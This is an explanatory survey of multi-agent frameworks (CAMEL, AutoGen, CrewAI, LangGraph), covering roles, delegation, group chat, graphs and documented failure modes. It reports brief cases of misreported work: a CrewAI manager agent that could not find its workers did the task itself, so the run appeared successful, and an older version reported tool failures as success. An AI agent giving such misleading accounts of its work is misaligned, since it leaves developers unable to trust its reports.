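# Role-based and hierarchical agent frameworks: CrewAI, CAMEL and LangGraph, their design, communication and failure modes

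## What agent frameworks do and how they are studied

An agent framework is a software library for building programs in which one or more language models carry out a task in several steps. The developer describes each agent, lists the tools it may use and sets the rules for passing one agent's output to another. The library then runs the models and keeps records. Four frameworks come up often in research on how such systems fail. In CAMEL and AutoGen, agents cooperate by conversation. CrewAI organises them by job descriptions and tasks, and in LangGraph the developer lays out the steps as a graph with a shared record.

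### From a chatbot to an agent

An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with instructions and usually with tools, so that it can take several steps towards a goal before anyone looks at the result. A chatbot, by contrast, waits for a person after each reply. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent as a model "autonomously using tools in a loop". On each turn, the program sends the model its instructions, the task and a list of tools, such as a web search or a database query. The model replies with either an answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the program reaches a limit that the developer set.

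Much therefore depends on the text that the program sends. A model's context window is all the text it can draw on when it generates a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists the instructions, every message, every tool result and the tool definitions among its contents. The model has no other information except what it learned in training, so an agent that needs last year's sales figures has them only if an earlier step put them in the window. Two agents that run on the same model share no context by default, and one can see what the other has read only if the framework copies it across.

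Context windows have become large, and most current Claude models take a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). But Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the window fills, an effect known as context rot. Part of the reason is that a text of *n* tokens has *n*² pairwise relationships for the model to track. To keep the context short, developers have the model summarise a long history and continue from the summary, or have a second agent do the reading and return only a summary. Such an agent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return one or two thousand, by Anthropic's figures. Anthropic acknowledges that summarising too aggressively can lose details that turn out to matter later.

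### What a framework adds

In a hypothetical example, a developer builds a team, meaning two or more agents working on one task, to write a short report on a company's sales last year. A researcher queries the sales database, a writer turns the findings into prose, and an editor approves the text or sends it back. The researcher reports that sales rose 4%, excluding one region. The writer leaves out the exclusion and writes that sales rose 4%. The editor has been told to check clarity and style, so it approves the paragraph. The report is wrong, although no tool failed and no program raised an error. This is a silent failure, a run that continues after a fault with no error signal and ends in a wrong result.

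Several features that a framework adds to the bare loop contributed to that outcome. One is the role, the text that describes who an agent is and what it is responsible for. The sample project on CrewAI's package page has a "Senior Data Researcher" with a goal and a backstory ("You're a seasoned researcher who finds relevant information"). This text goes into the context window with everything else. It influences the model's output but doesn't enforce anything, and an editor agent whose role mentions only style will probably check only style.

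The framework also carries messages between agents. In the example, it passed the researcher's note to the writer and the writer's draft to the editor, so the editor's context window never held the words about the region. The pattern of who can send messages to whom is the team's topology. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) treats a topology as a set of ordered pairs of agents. The sales team is a chain with two pairs. Connecting all three agents in both directions would give six pairs, including one from researcher to editor. With that link, the editor could at least have had both the note and the draft.

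The same paper formally defines an agent as a tuple (R, Y, P, S, T, f) of role, objectives, planning mechanisms, stored knowledge, tools, and a function f that maps observations and stored state to actions. The language model is f. A framework combines a set of agents with a communication structure, a shared environment, and orchestration logic that sets the order of execution, so two teams can use the same language model and differ in everything else.

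Frameworks also handle memory, retries and stopping rules. Memory determines what an agent's window holds on later turns, which may be the full history, a summary or records that the framework looks up. Retry rules cover calls that fail or return output that the program cannot use. A stopping rule ends the loop, typically after a maximum number of turns. *Agentic Frameworks for Reasoning Tasks* (Rasheed, Sami and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 frameworks on three sets of reasoning questions, and the severe failures came from these functions. CAMEL had not finished one question set after 11 days because its context kept growing. A framework called Upsonic cost $1,434 in a single day because it kept retrying when it could not extract answers from the model's output. AutoGen's agents kept exchanging messages, which lengthened the prompts without improving the answers, until the run had used up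 its quota. Mean accuracy, by contrast, varied by no more than 1.3 percentage points across twelve of the frameworks.

A run that lasts 11 days is easy to notice, but a framework can also hide a fault. CrewAI's changelog for version 1.15.9, from 2026, lists a change to "surface tool failures instead of reporting them as success". In the sales team, the old behaviour could have made a failed database query look successful.

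A developer can find such a fault by reading the trace, the recorded sequence of prompts, messages, tool calls and results in one run. In the sales team's trace, the exclusion would appear in the researcher's note but not in the writer's draft. Frameworks differ in how complete a trace they allow. Orogat and colleagues could retrieve every prompt from a program they built in LangGraph, but not the prompts that CrewAI generates internally when one agent passes work to another. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, from December 2024, had already warned that the extra layers in frameworks can obscure prompts and responses and make debugging harder. It advised starting by calling the model directly, since many patterns take only a few lines of code.

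### Who decides what runs next

A developer can fix the order in advance, so that the sales team always runs the researcher, then the writer, then the editor. Anthropic calls this kind of system a workflow and reserves "agent" for one in which the model directs its own process. Most framework documentation uses "agent" more broadly. In the simplest workflow, each model call works on the previous call's output, and the developer can put a programmed check between two steps. A check that rejected any draft without the researcher's exclusions would have caught the missing region, but the developer would have had to anticipate the problem.

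A manager agent can also decide the order during the run. The manager, which some frameworks call a supervisor, assigns tasks to worker agents and checks their work. Giving another agent a subtask and waiting for the result is called delegation. Anthropic recommends this arrangement for tasks whose parts can't be listed beforehand, such as a code change that may touch two files or twenty. A manager over the sales team could send the draft back to the researcher for a check, depending on what the model generates at that moment.

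Agents can also take turns in conversation, with each contribution prompting the next. Control then often moves by handoff, which means one agent passes control of the task to another and stops. In the sales team, a manager that delegates gets the researcher's note back and can still have it in its context window when the draft arrives, whereas a researcher that hands off has already finished by the time the writer leaves out the clause.

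Orogat and colleagues compared a fixed order of agents with delegation on one small job, planning a four-day trip from Boston to New York on a $500 budget. Both versions used planner, flight, hotel and budget agents running on gpt-4o-mini. The LangGraph version, which ran the agents in a fixed order, took four model calls and 138 input tokens. The CrewAI version, in which the planner delegated to the other three, took seven calls and 2,677 tokens. Delegation alone doesn't explain the difference, because the LangGraph version ran its tools as separate steps in the graph, while each CrewAI specialist needed a second call to read its tool's result.

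A fixed order of steps also doesn't determine what happens within a step. The same researchers let an agent in LangGraph decide whether to use a tool. When the instruction described the tool as optional, the agent didn't call it and produced no valid plan. An instruction that named the tool as the way to obtain prices worked.

These arrangements describe how a developer uses a library more than the library itself. According to its own page, CrewAI offers a sequential process, a hierarchical process that adds a manager automatically, and "Flows", in which the developer's code chooses the path. Microsoft (2026) likewise lists sequential, concurrent, handoff and group-chat patterns for its Agent Framework, the successor to AutoGen. Classifications of frameworks can miss this variety. Orogat and colleagues sort frameworks by who holds control and put CrewAI among those where the agents do. Rasheed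 and colleagues use five architectural types and file CrewAI under "role-based", separately from "hierarchical". Because a test of CrewAI covers one configuration, it is useful to check which one was tested.

### From CAMEL to the current releases

CAMEL appeared in March 2023 as a research project in which two agents with different roles talk through a task. Rasheed and colleagues place CrewAI and Microsoft's AutoGen in the same wave of frameworks since 2023. LangGraph comes from LangChain, a company that already had a library for connecting models to tools and data. The release list in LangChain's *langgraph 1.2.24* (2026) begins with version 0.0.8, dated 8 January 2024.

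AutoGen reached version 0.4 in January 2025, as VentureBeat reported. Its last release with new features came out on 30 September 2025, and two days later Microsoft announced that the project was entering maintenance mode, according to the data company Atlan. CrewAI and LangGraph were moving towards stable versions in the same weeks. CrewAI (2025) published its first 1.0 test version on 30 September, and LangChain released LangGraph 1.0.0 on 17 October.

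Maintenance mode for Microsoft's *AutoGen* at first meant bug fixes and security patches but no new features. Microsoft now calls the project "community managed" in its README and directs new users to its successor, Agent Framework. *Microsoft Agent Framework* (Ayswarrya G, 2026) dates version 1.0 of the successor to 3 April 2026.

The most recent LangGraph release on LangChain's list is 1.2.24, dated 20 November 2026. The most recent CrewAI release in Releasebot's *CrewAI Release Notes* (2026) is 1.15.45, dated 24 November, and the notes list fifteen releases since 23 October. One of these changed the default model, so a developer who had never specified a model could upgrade and find the same team of agents running on a different one.

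At this pace, published experiments nearly always use an old version, and those on AutoGen use software that Microsoft has stopped extending. Findings about a particular bug go out of date quickly, but those about a design, such as a chain whose last agent never receives the first agent's output, should last longer because all the current libraries still allow that design.

### Kinds of evidence

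Documentation describes how a framework's makers intend it to behave, but it is weak evidence of how components such as a manager agent actually behave. Much of the comparative literature has not gone far beyond documentation. Of the fifteen earlier comparisons that Rasheed and colleagues tabulate, four ran the frameworks on tasks, eight surveyed the field or compared designs, and three analysed material from GitHub. Benchmarks run several frameworks on the same tasks, ideally with the same model, and measure how they differ under those conditions. Traces show what went wrong in a given run, for instance that the region was lost between the note and the draft, but traces of failed runs alone cannot show how often the same slip does no harm. To study cause and effect, researchers use fault injection, deliberately introducing a fault at a chosen point to see what follows. They might delete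 the exclusion from the researcher's note and change nothing else. Such an experiment measures the fault's effects but not how often it arises by itself. Field reports, such as bug reports and accounts of deployed systems, show what users meet in practice. They depend on a user noticing that something is wrong, so they probably under-represent silent failures like the missing region.

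## CAMEL and AutoGen: agents that cooperate by conversation

In CAMEL and AutoGen, agents cooperate by exchanging messages. The conversation so far is both the record of the work and most of the information each agent has about it. Developers don't need to list the steps beforehand, but the order of work and when to stop then depend largely on what the models generate, whereas a workflow sets both in code.

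### CAMEL's role-playing

In *CAMEL* (2023), Li, Hammoud and colleagues had a second language model write the prompts that a person would otherwise write for a chatbot. In their running example, a human supplies an idea, "develop a trading bot for the stock market", and two roles, a Python programmer and a stock trader. Before the pair starts work, another agent, the task specifier, turns the idea into a specific task, in this case a bot that monitors social media for comments about a stock and trades on their sentiment. The researchers added this step because agents usually need a concrete task, and a person without expertise may find one hard to write. The human had never mentioned social media, so a model chose the trading strategy.

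The stock trader then acts as the "AI user", which plans the work and gives one instruction at a time. The programmer acts as the "AI assistant", which carries out each instruction. The trader first asks for the necessary Python libraries. The programmer's reply opens with "Solution:", lists the installation commands and closes with "Next request." The trader keeps asking for the next piece until it judges the task complete and sends an agreed end-of-task token, a fixed string that the surrounding program recognises.

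Formally, let *I*ₜ be the instruction at step *t* and *S*ₜ the solution, and let *M*ₜ be the set of all instruction–solution pairs up to that step. The AI user *U* and the assistant *A* then produce

*I*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*M*ₜ) and *S*ₜ₊₁ = *A*(*M*ₜ, *I*ₜ₊₁),

and the program adds the new pair to the set. Both models reread the whole conversation at every step. Apart from their opening prompts they had nothing else to go on, because in these experiments neither could run code or look anything up.

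The finished trading-bot session shows why that matters. The assistant defined a function called execute_trade that takes three arguments, later redefined it to take seven, and then wrote a loop that calls it both ways. Python keeps only the latest definition, so the three-argument call can't work. The AI user replied with the end-of-task token without pointing out the error.

### Inception prompting and the four faults

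Li and colleagues wrote prompts only for the start of a session, after which the two models prompted each other, a method they call inception prompting. They wrote one prompt for the task specifier and two nearly symmetrical ones for the AI user and the assistant. Much of the wording responds to faults the researchers had seen in earlier conversations, four of which they describe.

In role flipping, the assistant starts giving instructions and the AI user follows them. In a session about reviewing translated documents, the assistant answered an instruction with one of its own, using the format meant for the AI user to ask for the first document. The assistant may also repeat an instruction instead of carrying it out. When the AI user asked for an exercise to help actors take direction, the assistant announced an exercise and then repeated the request word for word.

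A flake reply promises work without doing any. Asked for a script that generates all possible input combinations, the assistant replied only that it would write one. The last fault is an endless loop in which the agents keep thanking each other or saying goodbye after the work has ended. In one session, an agent remarked that the two seemed to be stuck in a loop, but they went on saying goodbye.

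The main clauses and their purposes are as follows.

| Clause | What it guards against or secures |
|---|---|
| Assistant: "Never flip roles! Never instruct me!" | Role flipping |
| Assistant: start with "Solution:" and be specific | Flake replies and departures from the format |
| Assistant: end with "Next request." | A conversation that stalls before the task is done |
| Assistant: decline an impossible or improper instruction and explain why | Harmful, false or illegal output |
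| AI user: give instructions in only two forms, with or without an input | Irregular pairs that would be hard to reuse as training data |
| AI user: when the task is complete, send only the end-of-task token | Endless courtesies |

None of the paper's explanations deals specifically with repeated instructions. All these clauses are only text in a context window, so the researchers also used a program to monitor the conversation. The program ended the conversation when the AI user sent the end-of-task token or gave no instruction for three rounds, when the assistant gave an instruction, when either agent reached the model's token limit, or after 40 messages. The researchers warned that without a cap, a conversation that failed to end could involve thousands of model calls and cost hundreds of dollars.

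These stopping rules also give some evidence of how well the prompts worked. The researchers generated 25,000 conversations on general tasks by combining 50 assistant roles, 50 user roles and ten tasks for each pair. These conversations most often stopped because the assistant gave an instruction, which its prompt forbade. In a separate set of programming conversations, the most common reason was the token limit, because replies with code are long.

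When the researchers dropped the required phrases "Solution:" and "Next request.", more conversations reached the end-of-task token and fewer ended in a role flip, but flake replies increased markedly. Adding an agent that planned subtasks in advance had the same mixed effect. A conversation can also reach the end-of-task token without finishing the task, as the trading bot example shows.

### What the 76.3% result measured

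Li and colleagues tested CAMEL against a single call to gpt-3.5-turbo on 100 of the general tasks. GPT-4 condensed each CAMEL conversation into one final answer, and people compared it with the single-call answer without knowing which was which. Of 453 responses, 76.3% favoured CAMEL, 10.4% favoured the single call and 13.3% were draws. The 76.3% win rate that secondary summaries often quote is the share of votes in this preference test. With GPT-4 as the judge, CAMEL won 73% of the comparisons and lost 23%.

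The comparison was uneven in two ways. GPT-4, a stronger model than the one being tested, wrote the final text for the CAMEL side only. The researchers used it because it could process a whole conversation, and because a summary hid the format that would have revealed which answer was CAMEL's. The CAMEL pair could also exchange up to 40 messages, while the other side had one reply. The researchers acknowledge that people may prefer longer answers.

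In one sample, the task was to build a tool that suggests cuts to a film editor. CAMEL's answer included scripts that looked functional for extracting frames and tracking faces, but it left the analysis of the footage to the reader. The single call produced six general steps. A voter could reasonably prefer CAMEL's longer answer for its scripts, although neither answer delivered the tool.

This is also a 2023 result on gpt-3.5-turbo, a weak model by current standards. We can infer little from it about how two conversing agents would compare with one current agent that has tools and the same number of model calls.

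### From pairs to a workforce

The library still includes role-playing. CAMEL-AI's *Societies* documentation page lists the familiar prompt rules, along with an optional planner and an optional critic, an agent that reviews the assistant's responses. The page advertises "zero-role-flip" collaboration but gives no measurements, and it advises developers to monitor for infinite loops. In the sample program, the developer's own loop checks for the end-of-task token and stops after 50 turns. Each turn contains a message from both agents, so the limit is 100 messages, compared with the original 40. A developer who writes a different loop has to include both checks.

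CAMEL now has a hierarchy for larger teams, which CAMEL-AI's *We have added the Workforce module* announced in November 2024. According to CAMEL-AI's *Workforce*, a task agent splits the job into subtasks, and a coordinator assigns each one to the worker whose description fits best. Workers run in parallel where they can, and the program stores each result for any later subtask that needs it. A worker may be a single agent or a role-playing pair, so the 2023 design is still available as a component. The documentation's example pairs a solution architect with a software developer for up to five turns. *OWL*, a 2025 paper on the same architecture, argues in its abstract that separating planning from specialised work lets developers change the workers without redesigning the rest.

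When a subtask fails, Workforce can retry it, revise the plan or split the subtask further. According to CAMEL-AI's reference pages, it can also create a new worker when tasks fail repeatedly. It takes these steps only after the system registers a failure. A sales paragraph that omits a region looks like a completed subtask, so the program could store it and pass it on. Single-agent workers don't share memory by default, so an editor would have the researcher's original note only if the plan made it an input to the editing subtask.

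### AutoGen's group chat

AutoGen defines a participant more broadly than CAMEL did. In Microsoft's 2023 paper on the framework, a "conversable" agent is anything that can receive a message and reply, whether a language model, a person or a program produces the reply. The standard pair is an assistant that writes code and a user proxy that runs it and returns the output, or asks a human for input. If such a proxy had run the trading bot, it could have returned Python's error message for the faulty loop.

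With two agents, each automatically replies to the other's messages until a termination condition is met. The developer can write that condition in code, for example as a maximum number of replies, or can instruct a model to write a particular word when it has finished.

Three or more agents need some way of choosing the next speaker, and AutoGen's group chat provides it. In later versions, as Microsoft's *Selector Group Chat* describes, a model reads the conversation so far, along with each agent's name and description, and picks a speaker. That agent replies, and the program broadcasts the reply to the other agents and checks whether to stop. If not, the model picks the next speaker. Microsoft's *autogen_agentchat.teams* documents the default selection prompt, which tells the model that it is "in a role play game" and asks only for the next role. A badly written description can therefore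 lead the model to pick the wrong agent, even if the agents' own instructions are good.

Developers can have the agents speak in a fixed rotation, or write a function that picks the next speaker by rule, instead of leaving the choice to a model. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, the function gives the turn to a planning agent after every specialist's message and otherwise lets the model choose. Microsoft advises developers to write such a function or split up the task if the selection prompt has several conditions for each agent.

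The documentation also includes a complete run. A planner, a web searcher and a data analyst, all using gpt-4o, work out which Miami Heat player scored the most points in one basketball season and how his rebounds changed between two later seasons. The planner's prompt grew from 161 tokens on its first turn to 528 on its last. The searcher's prompts grew from 368 to 460 and then 585 tokens over three consecutive turns. The six agent calls used 2,598 prompt tokens in total, excluding speaker selection, which sends the history in an additional prompt each time a model chooses the next speaker.

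This growth is quadratic. If each message adds *m* tokens, the agent writing message *k* must first process (*k* − 1)*m* tokens of earlier messages, for a total of *mn*(*n* − 1)/2 over *n* messages. With 200-token messages, the agents process 9,000 tokens of earlier messages in a ten-message conversation and 156,000 in a 40-message one. Li and colleagues gave the same reason for their cap, and such growth also left CAMEL's benchmark run unfinished.

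### The sales report as a conversation

Suppose the researcher, writer and editor from the sales example work as a group chat. The user's request is 50 tokens long. The selecting model picks the researcher, which queries the database and posts a 150-token note that sales rose 4%, excluding one region. The writer then has 200 tokens of conversation in its window, and posts a 300-token draft that doesn't mention the exclusion. The editor's window then holds 500 tokens, including the draft and the researcher's note.

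The editor can now compare the two texts, because it has the note it never received in the chain, and it posts a 100-token correction. The writer produces a new draft of the same length, and the editor approves it with the word "TERMINATE". Over five turns, the agents have processed 2,250 tokens of conversation, and the selecting model has processed about the same number. A chain that passed on only the previous output would have processed 500 tokens but delivered an incorrect report.

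The broadcast makes the correction possible but doesn't guarantee it. The editor may still check only the style and approve the first draft, and the run would then end because the stopping rule checks only for a word, not whether the report is right. The selecting model might also choose the editor before there is a draft. Or the writer and the editor could keep revising until they reach the message limit, leaving a comment as the last message instead of a finished report. Even a successful run returns the whole conversation, ending with the editor's approval, so the program that started the team has to find the report in it.

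The old transcript can also affect the next job. AutoGen keeps the conversation in the team and in every agent after a task ends, unless the developer resets it. If the same team then reported on a second company, the first company's sales figures would still be in each agent's context window.

In return, the developer gets a system that can handle steps nobody foresaw. For example, if the database turned out to hold two conflicting totals, the writer could ask about them and the selecting model could bring the researcher back. This flexibility is of little use for a report that always goes through the same three steps, where a fixed order with a programmed check would be cheaper and easier to predict. MetaGPT, another framework from 2023, has its agents exchange structured documents instead of conversing freely.

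### What replaced AutoGen

Microsoft has stopped adding features to AutoGen, which now has two successors. The official one, Agent Framework, combines ideas from AutoGen with Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's other library for building agents. Microsoft published a release candidate in February 2026 and version 1.0 that April, when it promised stable interfaces and long-term support and told AutoGen users that it was time to migrate (Microsoft, 2026). A copy of the migration guide on Mintlify lists GroupChatBuilder as the replacement for AutoGen's model-selected chat.

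AG2 is a fork of AutoGen that continues the original code as a separate project. AG2's *Beyond AutoGen* describes the fork as a community project led by AutoGen's original creators. AG2's Python package is still named autogen, so a paper that reports results "on AutoGen" needs to specify which project and version it used.

The list of patterns understates how much execution has changed between AutoGen and Agent Framework. According to Microsoft's migration guide, AutoGen's graph feature broadcast every message to all agents and used the graph only to decide which agent went next. In Agent Framework's workflows, the graph's connections carry the messages. A step starts when its input arrives, receives only what a connection delivers, and can be an ordinary function instead of an agent.

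Agents in the new framework also keep no history between calls unless the developer gives them a session object, whereas AutoGen's assistants kept history automatically. Workflows can save checkpoints and resume from them, or pause until a person approves a step. According to Microsoft, AutoGen's teams had neither feature built in.

AG2 is moving in a similar direction. AG2's *Migration · Group Chat* explains how to turn a group chat into a declared graph of permitted transitions. A central hub checks each message against the graph and closes the conversation after a set number of turns or at the end of a sequence. One example sequence is a researcher, a writer and an editor. The module is in beta, and developers can still write their own rules for choosing a speaker.

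Both projects now offer explicit graphs, which suggests that their developers found free conversation hard to control. According to Microsoft's guide, AutoGen's high-level teams could become limiting for complex behaviour, and the low-level alternative was too complex for most users. Neither project's documentation measures whether the new designs fail less often. For the sales team, targeted connections would save tokens, but a graph that passes each agent's output only to the next agent could bring back the original error.

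## CrewAI: job descriptions, tasks and a manager agent

In CrewAI, the developer writes a job description for each agent and a list of tasks. The agents don't share one conversation. Either the developer's settings determine what each agent reads before it starts work, or a manager agent writes that text during the run. Using a manager makes a team more flexible, but users often complain about the manager on CrewAI's forum.

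### Agents, tasks and crews

An Agent object has a role, a goal, a backstory and, usually, tools. A Task has a description and an expected output, and can also name an agent and the earlier tasks whose outputs it needs. A Crew combines agents and tasks with a process, the rule for running them. Developers can write all this in Python or in settings files. CrewAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists a switch to JSON for these files in June.

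In the sales team, the researcher might have the role "Sales Researcher", the goal "find accurate sales figures" and a backstory about years spent on company accounts. Its task could have the description "find out how sales changed last year" and the expected output "the growth rate, with anything the figure leaves out". CrewAI fills a template with these strings. The role, backstory and goal become the agent's opening instructions. The description and expected output become the request, followed by any outputs from earlier tasks as context. Because the expected output is only a request, the task still counts as complete if the researcher returns just the growth rate, unless the developer has added a check.

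### The sequential process

By default, a crew runs its tasks in the order listed, and each output becomes context for later tasks. The developer can choose which outputs a task receives. CrewAI's *Collaboration* includes sample code for a researcher, a writer and an editor, in which the writing task receives the research but the editing task receives only the draft. A developer who copied that pattern for the sales report would reproduce the original error, and could fix it by adding the research task to the editing task's context list.

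The code copies each output in full between these tasks, without a model selecting or rewording it, so any faults are copied too. CrewAI has an option that returns a tool's result directly as the agent's answer, and its May 2026 changelog lists a fix to stop error messages from becoming final answers in this way. In a sequential crew, the next agent could have received such a message as if it were research.

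Agents in a sequential crew can also pass work to each other if the developer turns on the allow_delegation setting, which is off by default. The setting gives an agent the tools for delegating but doesn't make the model use them. The forum thread *Agent Delegation Issue* describes a team built on gpt-4o-mini to collect data about plant species. When one agent found gaps in the data, it was supposed to send the job back to the agent that searched for sources. It had permission to delegate but didn't, and the run went straight on to the summary.

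### One delegation, step by step

CrewAI's *Hierarchical Process* describes a process in which a manager assigns work based on each agent's role and abilities and checks the results. The developer either chooses a language model for CrewAI's default manager or supplies a custom manager agent. The tasks still run in order.

A long reply in the forum thread *Does hierarchical process even work?* explains the mechanism. For each task, CrewAI gives the manager two tools, one for delegating work and one for asking questions, and writes the roles of the available workers into the tools' descriptions. To delegate, the manager's model has to write three pieces of text. In the sales team they might be:

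- **Task:** "Write one paragraph on last year's sales."
- **Context:** "Sales rose 4% on the previous year."
- **Coworker:** "Writer"

CrewAI looks for a worker with that role, creates a temporary task from the first two texts and runs the worker on it. CrewAI then returns the worker's answer to the manager as a tool result. The manager's model generates the next step, which may be another delegation, a question or the final answer.

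The writer's context window contains its own job description and those two texts. The original task, its expected output and the researcher's note are in the manager's context window, and the library doesn't copy them to the writer's. In the chain, the writer left out an exclusion it had been given, but here even a careful writer can't restore the exclusion because the manager didn't pass it on.

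The question tool works the same way, with a question in place of the task. Its description, which appears in an error log in the forum thread *How you define the Manager agent in the Crew*, says that coworkers "know nothing about the question, so share absolute everything you know". This is good advice, but it is only part of the prompt. The code can check that the context is text, and in the logged case it rejected a dictionary, but it can't check that the text contains everything relevant.

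A question also doesn't resume an earlier exchange, because CrewAI has reset an agent's messages between calls since version 1.14.4, released in May 2026. If the manager asks the researcher whether the 4% covers every region, the researcher no longer has its earlier query result in its context window, so it has to query the database again or rely on what the manager included with the question. CrewAI's optional memory of past interactions may retrieve the missing detail.

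The manager validates work through the same loop. Its model reads each worker's answer and either accepts it or asks for more. CrewAI's pages don't describe a separate test for results, so the strictness of the check depends on the model and its prompt.

### The coworker that could not be found

In June 2025, a user reported on CrewAI's forum that a manager agent couldn't delegate to its workers. The thread, *Hierarchical Process - Manager Cannot Delegate Issue*, includes a small configuration that reproduces the fault. In it, a project manager was supposed to have one agent write a paragraph on teamwork and another review it. The manager called the delegation tool with "report_writer" as the coworker. The tool returned a message that this coworker wasn't found and that the only valid option was "project_manager", the manager itself. The manager kept trying to delegate or asking for help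 until the run timed out.

One reply attributed such errors to models getting names wrong. Another blamed the tool, arguing that CrewAI often failed to fill in the list of coworkers when it loaded a hierarchical crew from settings files. That reply linked to a bug report with a proposed patch. The thread was still active in April 2026, according to CrewAI's forum index.

The posted configuration supports a simpler explanation. CrewAI's code builds the list of coworkers separately for each task. The manager can address every worker in the crew unless the developer has assigned the task to an agent, in which case it can address only that agent. This user had assigned the only task to the project manager, so the manager's only permitted coworker was itself. Removing the assignment should have restored the full list.

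The next call would probably have failed as well. CrewAI matches the coworker's name against the agents' roles, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. The writer's role was "Content Writer", and "report_writer" was only its label in the settings file. Following a workaround they had seen recommended, the user had told the manager in its backstory to use these labels. CrewAI uses a role both to describe the agent to the model and to look the agent up, so a developer who rewrites a role also changes the name the manager has to supply.

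Delegation can fail even when the manager model gets the coworker's name right. In *Coworker mentioned not found*, a manager running on a small Llama model used "Market Research Analyst", the name its user had given the agent, and the tool again offered only the manager's own role. The user in *Issue: Only Manager Agent Appears in self.agents* added logging and found that the workers never entered the crew's list of agents, so task assignment can't be the only cause. That manager, unable to find any coworkers, did the task itself. For someone who reads only the final output, this is worse than a loop because the run appears to have worked. A sales manager agent in the same position could write a fluent report without any agent having queried the database.

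The documentation's example of a hierarchical crew has a related problem. CrewAI lists a "Project Manager" among the ordinary agents, assigns the task to it and also names a model for the manager, so the library would build a second, default manager. Under the assignment rule, that manager could address only the "Project Manager", not the researcher or the writer. According to the reply that explains the mechanism, developers should keep the manager out of the agents list, as CrewAI does on its page about the hierarchical process.

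Some apparent delegation errors have another cause. A user in *Manager agent delegates task to wrong agent in a hierarchical process* built a support crew with a technical task and a billing task, then submitted a ticket about a modem with no lights. The final answer began "Not a billing issue" and suggested checking the power supply. The process runs every task in order, whatever the ticket is about, and a crew's final result is the output of its last task. The billing task came last, so it probably produced this answer after the technical task had already dealt with the modem.

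### Loops, remedies and checks

Agents with permission to delegate can pass a task back and forth indefinitely. CrewAI's documentation recommends letting the manager delegate and turning delegation off for the specialists. Code enforces this restriction, because a specialist without the delegation tools can't pass the task back, whereas most of the other advice on the same pages changes only the text that a model reads.

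| Documented remedy | How it takes effect |
|---|---|
| Give agents specific roles that don't overlap | Prompt wording |
| State the audience, length and reasons to delegate in the task description | Prompt wording |
| Write "collaboration guidelines" in the backstory | Prompt wording |
| Turn delegation off for specialists | Code withholds the tools |
| List earlier tasks as context | Code copies their outputs |
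| Limit an agent's iterations | Code ends the loop |

Turning off delegation for workers doesn't stop a manager from looping on its own. In the June 2025 case, both workers had delegation off, and the manager still repeated its failing request. In *Hierarchical process in CrewAI in 2025*, another user described a manager that kept discussing until the run crashed. CrewAI has since addressed part of this problem. Release notes reproduced by Releasebot list a fix on 23 October 2026 to stop agents from repeating the same tool call. A change on 1 November made the library warn about repeated calls and keep completed work when it stops an agent. A manager that rewords its request each time may not trigger this rule, so developers still need an iteration limit.

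None of these measures gives the manager better evidence. In *CrewAI Hierarchical Process*, a user gave a custom manager a tool for updating a travel itinerary. The run failed with the message "orange", and it worked once the user removed the tool. A sales manager with no database tool can check the writer's draft against the researcher's note, but not the note against the data. If the researcher had left the exclusion out of its note, the manager could only ask the researcher about it, and would first need a reason to suspect that something was missing.

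Developers may also find it hard to tell whether delegation took place. The documentation's monitoring example runs a function after each step that searches the output text for "Delegate work to coworker", the name of the delegation tool. An agent that mentions the tool in an answer would trigger a match, and so might a call that ended in "coworker not found". The search would miss a real delegation if the step's output didn't include the name. Recent versions also emit an event when a tool call finishes, which is a more direct record, but a developer still has to check the result to see whether the worker ran.

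### The sales report under both processes

Suppose the developer sets up the sales report as three sequential tasks. The run takes four model calls. The researcher makes two, one to request the database query and one to write the note, and the writer and editor make one each. Whether the editor can catch the missing region depends on the editing task's context list, a single line of settings that the developer can inspect before the run.

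In a hierarchical crew, the developer could replace the three tasks with a single one, "write a short report on last year's sales", and leave it unassigned. The manager can then delegate to all three workers. It makes one model call for each delegation and another for the final answer, so the run takes eight model calls if nothing goes wrong.

Because of the extra calls, the manager is the only agent in this team whose context window ends up holding the researcher's note, the writer's draft and the editor's verdict. It can detect that the exclusion is missing and send the draft back, or ask the researcher to query the missing region. But the manager also wrote the writer's context, so it may have dropped the clause itself. If the manager gave the editor only the draft, the editor would have no more information than the editor in the chain.

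A developer might instead keep the three tasks, each assigned to its worker, and switch the crew to the hierarchical process. The manager would then handle each task in turn and could address only the assigned worker, so during the editing task it could not return to the researcher. The run would take ten calls, with two from the manager for each task, and the order would still be fixed. This setup would add the manager's calls while ruling out most of the decisions a manager is meant to make.

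### Fixed control with Flows

According to CrewAI's README, crews are for autonomy and Flows, in which code sets the path, are for precise control. One participant in the modem discussion rebuilt the support team as a Flow, with a separate step that decides which agents take part. The participant compared the hierarchical process to a school group project in which everybody tackles the same problem at once.

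A Flow is a set of Python functions with labels that determine when each one runs. CrewAI's development rules, its instructions for writing code with the library, explain the main labels. "Start" marks an entry point, and "listen" makes a function run after another has finished. A "router" returns the name of the path to take next. A function can also wait for all of several others to finish, or for just one of them. The functions share a state object, which the developer can save and recover in a later run. Any function may contain ordinary code, one model call or a whole crew.

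In a sales Flow, the research step could store the growth rate and a list of excluded regions in the state. After the writing step, a router could check whether the draft names every region on the list and return "approve" or "rewrite". A counter could end the loop after a few rounds; one of CrewAI's samples stops after five. The models still write the note and the draft, but they no longer choose which agent works next or which parts of the note reach the check.

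For this to work, the researcher has to return data that the code can read. CrewAI's structured outputs let a developer declare the fields a task must return and their types, so an answer that lacks a declared field for excluded regions doesn't match. A researcher that overlooks the exclusion can still return an empty list, which has the right type. The November 2026 release notes also list a change that makes CrewAI rework JSON that doesn't match the declared format instead of failing. This keeps a formatting error from stopping a run, but it makes mismatches harder to notice.

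A task guardrail checks an output before the crew moves on. The basic form is a function that returns pass or fail, with a message explaining any failure, and the agent can retry up to a set limit. The sample in CrewAI's development rules rejects research shorter than 500 characters and requires at least one of the words "conclusion", "finding" or "result". A long note containing one of those words would pass even if it never mentioned the exclusion. For the sales team, a function that checks the draft for the region's name would be shorter and more useful. CrewAI also has guardrails in which a language model judges the output, but these checks again depend on a prompt.

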